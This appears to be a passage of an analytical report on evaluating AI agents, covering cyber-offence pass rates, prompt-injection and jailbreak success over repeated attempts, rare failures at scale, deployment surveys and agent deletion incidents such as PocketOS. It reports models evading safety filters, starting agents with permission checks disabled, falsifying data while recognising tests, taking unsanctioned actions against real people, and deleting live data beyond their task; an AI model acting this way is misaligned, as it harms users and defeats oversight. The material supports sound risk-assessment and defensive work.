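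The two results aren't comparable. If every flaw had been equally hard for Mythos 5.1, it would have succeeded at least once in five attempts on 98% of them, so the counting rule alone could explain nearly all of the gap. OpenAI also warns that GPT-6 Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data. Noze's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* lists scores of 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a newer set, which OpenAI built from flaws published after the training data ended.

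*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports both whether a model ever succeeded and how often it did so in ten long attack scenarios. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the scenarios, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once in six, with an average of 27%. Reporting both measures lets readers assess the risk from an attacker who can retry as well as from one who can't.

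The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports how many attempts complete an attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers two small networks without active defences, where the agent starts with access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The counts for Zero Energy come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The last column uses the unbiased formula from the first section.

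| Network | Model | Successful attempts | Estimated pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 97% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 71% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 71% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 0% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 100% |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 succeeded in all twelve of its attempts, which shows with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is above 78%. When a model succeeds this reliably, the choice between pass@1 and pass@k hardly matters. The time and money an attempt takes matter more. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, reports that the fastest attempt took five hours and 18 minutes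 and cost about $50. AISI had turned the models' cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get these results.

AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, focusing on the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This is a demanding standard for assessing a threat, because an attacker who can easily retry might accept one success in ten and could therefore attempt much longer tasks than the 80% horizon suggests.

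### From test results to risk decisions

OpenAI rates a model's cyber risk as Critical, the highest level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a few successes can be enough. In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra, and in September it concluded that the model had reached it.

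Part of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. The model took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. It took less than 12 hours to gain higher privileges on a hardened operating system. The system card gives no success rate for these tests. One success proves that the model can do this, but a success rate would help estimate how many attackers could repeat it.

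An average would have looked less alarming. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the seven in the hardest group and didn't break into any fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the Critical level and added safeguards, including monitoring the model's tool use and limiting its most sensitive cyber skills to vetted users.

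Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, even though it exploited known Firefox crashes in 245 of 250 attempts. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, succeeded in 221. The higher tier requires a model to carry out whole operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack, so greater reliability with known flaws isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic nevertheless judged the model strong enough to need extra safeguards. The two companies define their levels differently, so the levels don't show which model is more dangerous.

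OpenAI adjusts its biology scores by counting refusals as correct answers. This raised GPT-6 Astra's result on one set of laboratory questions from 63.3% to 90.0%, above OpenAI's warning level of 80%. The adjustment assumes that someone could eventually get past every refusal and that the model would then answer correctly. This may overstate the danger, but it prevents safety training from hiding a dangerous ability. The model exceeded the warning levels on three of the four tests relevant to novices, and OpenAI applied its second-highest risk level as a precaution.

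Government evaluators usually advise others rather than decide whether to release a model. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments after the Zero Energy result.

### Attack success after one attempt and after many

Evaluators who test an agent's own defences increasingly report how attack success grows with the number of attempts. Many of these tests cover prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has a benchmark of about 1,800 such attacks from public competitions. The table shows the chance of at least one success, as reported by Anthropic.

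| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

On a nearly identical set of attacks, OpenAI reports attack success rates after 15 attempts of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most other leading models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53%.

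Fable 5.1's results include only five successful attacks in 7,124 attempts. If the success rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 7%, but with so few successes, anything from 2% to 15% is plausible.

Extrapolating like this can go badly wrong when attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Eight independent attempts would have reached about the same rate, so presumably some of the tasks resisted every attack. When the same model worked in a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a single figure for a model can be very misleading. On a similar screen-based test of Fable 5.1, with 200 attempts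 at each of 14 scenarios, attacks succeeded at least once in two scenarios.

Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gives it 200 attempts at each. The next table shows the results for the newest and strongest version of the attacker. The safeguard is a probe that inspects what the agent reads before the agent acts on it.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probe | Scenarios with a success, no probe | Successful attempts, with probe | Scenarios with a success, with probe |
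|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 36 of 40 | 16% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 38 of 40 | 13% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 40 of 40 | 18% | 40 of 40 |

For Fable 5.1, the probe stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but it fully protected only two more scenarios. Someone who looked only at the success rate per attempt would greatly overestimate how much the probe helps against an attacker with 200 attempts. The probe could still help a lot in practice if each blocked attempt can reveal the attacker.

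All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in this test went through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system sends requests to that model when a filter suspects a cyber risk. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An attacker who can retry will eventually reach the weakest component, so the defender has to secure every one.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who trains on the test scenarios. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The results are therefore better for comparing defences than for predicting how often real attacks will succeed.

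OpenAI applies pass^k to the defending model in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts allowed. OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection instead average over single attempts, and the share the model resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. If the attempts were independent, this gain of less than four percentage points would raise the chance of resisting 100 in a row from 2% to 81%.

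Extra attempts sometimes help an attacker only a little. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. When an attacking model could revise its prompts after a refusal, most confirmed successes came within the first one or two revisions. The study checked every apparent success a second time, because even rare grading errors add up over so many attempts.

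### Unskilled and persistent attackers

Best-of-k results may exaggerate the threat from unskilled users. Evaluators typically choose the task, set up the tools, turn the safeguards off and use an automatic grader to find the successes. When Anthropic had outside professionals test Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, one team spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working attack from the model alone. In four sessions the team did get one with the help of a second, weaker model, but this took a lot of manual work. Another team sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use. Most novices would probably do worse than these professionals.

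A provider can also limit the number of attempts. OpenAI may restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly try to get dangerous help, so a user with a 2% chance of success per attempt may never reach 100 attempts. For such users, pass@1 or pass@k for a small k seems more realistic than pass@100.

Single attempts can understate what a patient, well-funded group could do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models, found that each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same amount of progress, without levelling off. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, but allows up to 100 million on its simulated networks and expects that even more would help. The lower limit makes models easier to compare but understates what they can do.

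Account bans don't work against models that people can download, because an attacker can run them privately. The only limits on k are then the cost of computation and the chance that the target notices. The many software flaws still awaiting a fix add to the risk by giving attackers more targets to try. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports success rates with 95% confidence intervals for one such open-weight model, which the UK and US governments tested jointly.

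A risk assessment should therefore state which actor it assumes and how many attempts, k, that actor can make. A novice with one account might make five, and a criminal group with its own computers might make several thousand.

### Rare failures across millions of uses

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. If people use it millions of times, each ordinary request counts as an attempt, and a failure too rare to show up in testing will happen to someone.

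To estimate how often this might happen, OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have continued 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's earlier work. A monitoring model flagged 34 of these (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without permission, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 flags. Halving the failure rate doesn't reduce the total harm if people use the new model more than twice as much.

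No flags reached the highest severity level, which covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. With 95% confidence, such flags occur in fewer than about one task in 18,000, so a million tasks could still include up to about 55. The estimates also depend on the monitoring model's judgment and on simulated responses from the agent's tools. Customers' tasks may differ from those of OpenAI's staff.

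Small tests can miss rare failures. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts at a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 100 attempts has an 84% chance of finding no cases, and about 1,760 attempts are needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 attempts, so a small test was enough to find the problem in that model. Apollo warns that GPT-6 Astra often recognised that it was being tested, so its low rate is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

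In its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model got around safety filters or started other agents with permission checks turned off. These made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, which could still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses, whether or not the failures are independent. But failures with a shared cause can happen at the same time. If an agent mishandles a newsletter's unusual format, a thousand customers who receive that newsletter may all have a problem on the same morning.

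Searching for rare failures takes many attempts, and the attempts themselves can do harm. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in a cyber test in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 attempts by seven models. This 8% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned some safety filters off.

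## Surveys and incident reports from deployed agents

Evaluators can count every attempt an agent makes in a test, but few companies publish such counts for deployed agents. The public evidence on deployed agents therefore consists mostly of surveys, incident reports and usage data from developers.

### Changes without human approval

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asks companies whether they let changes go live after automated tests, without human review. In August, 56% of respondents at companies with autonomous agents said they already allowed this for some changes or would within a year, down from 75% in July (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*).

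| Answer in August 2026 | All 140 respondents | Companies with autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow it for some low-risk agents or changes | 27% | 32% |
| Building towards it within 12 months | 20% | 24% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 35% | 42% |
| Unsure | 2% | 2% |
| Have no autonomous agents | 16% | – |

Fewer than a third of the companies with agents had taken this step, and only for specific low-risk cases. The rest of the 56% planned to take it.

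The drop from 75% is probably not just chance. About 118 of the August respondents had autonomous agents, and if July's group was about as large, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is roughly 7 to 31 percentage points. But the interval doesn't account for differences between the two surveys' respondents, who were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August one, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the figure also fell among decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

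Other results suggest that the groups differed in ways VentureBeat didn't measure. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is probably too large to be a real change in company practice. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that two thirds of the 157 companies in an earlier survey allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* dates that survey to June and gives the figure as 66%. Companies are unlikely to have loosened their rules in July and tightened them sharply in August. The surveys are better evidence that many companies were considering unreviewed changes in mid-2026 than that companies were becoming more cautious.

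In August, 61% of respondents whose companies test agents before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed those tests and then failed a customer within the past year. This fits the re-checks in which stricter tests rejected work that earlier tests had accepted. But 61% is the share of companies with at least one failure, so it depends on how many changes they release. A company that releases 100 changes a year, each with a 1% chance of such a failure, has a 63% chance of at least one.

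### Limits on steps and access

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents, 86 of whom had an agent in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams. Sixty survey respondents answered a question about how many steps their agent took before a person intervened. Of these, 68% said no more than about ten, and 47% said fewer than five.

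Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the agent's outputs. With so few answers, the share among similar practitioners could be from 57% to 86%. The 74% also includes checks during development, so it doesn't mean that 74% of the agents needed permission to act.

The interviews help explain how companies can use agents that fail as often as those in the repeated-run experiments. One team gave its agent read-only access to live systems, so it could investigate faults and write a report for engineers but not change anything. Other teams kept an agent's changes in an isolated copy until the changes passed rule-based checks. Many companies started with their own employees as users, because mistakes did less harm there and an expert was nearby. These measures make failures less harmful, so the agent doesn't need to succeed as often.

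Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent, so they had no pass@1 or pass@k for it. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. Every team that used a model as a judge also had people check outputs, typically those the judge scored with low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

Pan and colleagues collected data between April and November 2025, when the leading models were much weaker, and recruited partly through their own professional networks. They caution against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry, but more recent examples look similar. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, describes agents that run grid-planning simulations at Duke Energy and help prepare credit memos at DBS Bank. Engineers at Duke still make the decisions, and people at DBS are responsible for the final analysis.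 Lorica warns that most published results on such projects come from vendors or the companies themselves.

Surveys can also reach the wrong people. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) discarded nine of 89 survey responses because the respondents didn't appear to have built a software-engineering agent. Qualified respondents may still misjudge their own work. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

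### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent was the code editor Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It did this with a single command, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the command deleted both the database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane told Aquino (2026), for *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he then started getting texts because systems were going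 down.

Several checks that could have prevented this were missing or too weak:

- **A delay.** Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately.
- **A narrower token.** Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account.
- **An enforced rule.** The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing outside the model enforced this.

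Crane blamed Railway for not offering restricted tokens. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replied for Railway that it did, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. The lack of a delay before deletion had already come up on Railway's support forum. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and an employee confirmed that deletions by direct command were immediate and permanent. The customer didn't say whether an agent had sent the command.

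Crane first restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday after the deletion, renters arrived to collect cars, but his customers had no record of the bookings, so he helped rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct commands.

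Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is weak evidence about the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an angry question and may have produced a plausible story.

### Lecture notes and a television season

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). The task required changing files, but the agent could evidently also delete them without confirmation. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a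 Professor's Law Notes*, points out that the recovery worked only because the version history was out of Claude's reach.

The case with the most lasting loss is also the least certain. In October 2026, the Swedish edition of the competition show *The Challenge* lost its finished season shortly before the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites anonymous sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet, who said that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted the season. The agent's task is unknown. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI.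 Both accounts could be partly right, because if an agent was involved, a person must have given it access.

### What a test score would have told the deployer

If an agent deletes something important in one task out of 10,000, these deletions lower its true pass@1 by only 0.01 percentage points, and a small test would probably miss them. A company running 20 tasks a day would see a deletion about once every 500 working days on average, so a year without one would be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

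Pass@k would reveal even less, because a success on another attempt would hide the deletion. Pass^k would count the attempt as a failure if the grader detected the deletion. A grader that checked only whether the staging task worked might have passed the PocketOS attempt. Similarly, a grader in Rahman and colleagues' study passed an agent that had deleted the only copy of an experiment.

A test environment would probably not have included Crane's token either. The harm depended on what the agent could reach at PocketOS, which no general benchmark measures. Crane would have learned more from listing what each of his tokens could delete and trying to restore a backup. With the 48-hour delay, the same mistake would have been only an inconvenience.

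### Incidents without a denominator

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The collection can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same period or how many cases companies didn't disclose. The 188 cases would amount to one in about 5,300 tasks if agents had carried out a million, but one in 5.3 million if they had carried out a billion. Cyera sells data security products and benefits from alarm about agents.

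Dramatic cases are the most likely to become public, and incident records may not include later corrections. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery. Incident reports are still useful for finding missing safeguards. One well-documented case was enough to show that Railway's direct commands needed a delay.

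Developers' usage data can supply part of the denominator. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified almost a million actions by customers' agents. It judged that 73% had a person involved in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are fairly reassuring, but 0.8% is about 8,000 actions in the sample, and a long task can contain hundreds of actions. Some of the actions may have been simulated, and Anthropic can't see later reviews in a customer's own systems.

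Usage data also show that trust grows with experience. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they may have switched from approving each action to stepping in when they see a problem.

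### How much human approval protects

The surveys treat human approval as the main safeguard, but an experiment suggests that some kinds of approval catch few dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands as it worked. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, missing a larger share than the radiologists did when an AI system gave them wrong ratings. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

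An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default instead of manual approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

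In real use, people approve 97% of requests to run commands. Most of these commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they review a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. A company that reviews each finished change before release may therefore get much more protection than one whose staff approve each command.

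Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the manual group may have included riskier work. Because all the sessions had been flagged, neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use.

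Neither these figures nor Anthropic's own examples of success show how often unattended work is correct. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, leaves research agents running overnight, and Adobe uses agents to build and check its pricing pages, but people at both companies review the resulting changes. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.
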